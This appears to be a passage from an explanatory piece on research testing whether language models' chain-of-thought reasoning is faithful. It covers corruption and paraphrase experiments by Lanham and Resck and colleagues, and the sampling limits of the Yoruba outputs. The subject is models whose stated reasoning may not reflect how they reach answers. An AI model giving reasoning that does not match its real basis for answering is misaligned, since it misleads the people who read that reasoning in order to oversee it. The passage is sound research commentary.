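An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model recalled the fact, because the model might have copied the answer from its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that models almost always state their answer near the end of their reasoning, and changing one earlier word leaves that statement in place. Replacing the whole reasoning with dots gives better evidence because it also removes the stated answer, and the results show a similar pattern.

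A changed answer after a paraphrase can count for or against faithfulness, depending on whether the paraphrase kept the meaning. Lanham and colleagues would take a changed answer as a sign of unfaithfulness, because the meaning should have stayed the same. Resck and colleagues take it as a sign that the answer depends on the reasoning, because their paraphrases altered the text substantially and changed the answer twice as often as the one-word mistakes did.

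### When most of the Yoruba outputs are missing

Resck and colleagues could test only outputs that contained both reasoning and an answer in the required format. About 97% of English outputs met this requirement, but only 35% of Yoruba outputs did, so the Yoruba outputs they tested may not be typical of what the models write in Yoruba.

The share of valid outputs also varied greatly by model. In Yoruba, it was 69% for Qwen, 53% for Gemma, 13% for Llama and 4% for Aya. Aya's 4% is about 54 outputs, or roughly seven per subject. The analysis averages the results for each combination of model, subject and language and gives every average equal weight. This stops Qwen from dominating the Yoruba results, but an average over seven outputs counts as much as an English average over nearly 250.

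When Resck and colleagues left out Aya and Llama, the trend for knowledge subjects after a one-word change shrank from −0.16 to −0.06. It was still statistically significant, but the difference between knowledge subjects and mathematics and logic was not. The same was true when they used only averages of at least 30 outputs. With dots, the difference was significant in 19 of 21 analyses. Their evidence that models depend more on their reasoning in languages with less text is therefore stronger than their evidence that this pattern is specific to knowledge subjects.

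As a rough estimate, assume that every model and subject had the same shares of valid and affected outputs. Of 100 knowledge questions in Yoruba, 35 would have valid outputs, and a one-word mistake would affect about 12 of them. In English, it would affect about 4 of 97 valid outputs, or at most 7 of 100 if it also affected the three missing ones. Yoruba would therefore have the higher rate even if the mistake affected none of its 65 missing outputs. But the models differed greatly. If most of the affected Yoruba answers came from the few valid outputs of Aya and Llama, the mistake could affect fewer than 7 of the 100 Yoruba answers, and the missing outputs could then reverse the comparison.
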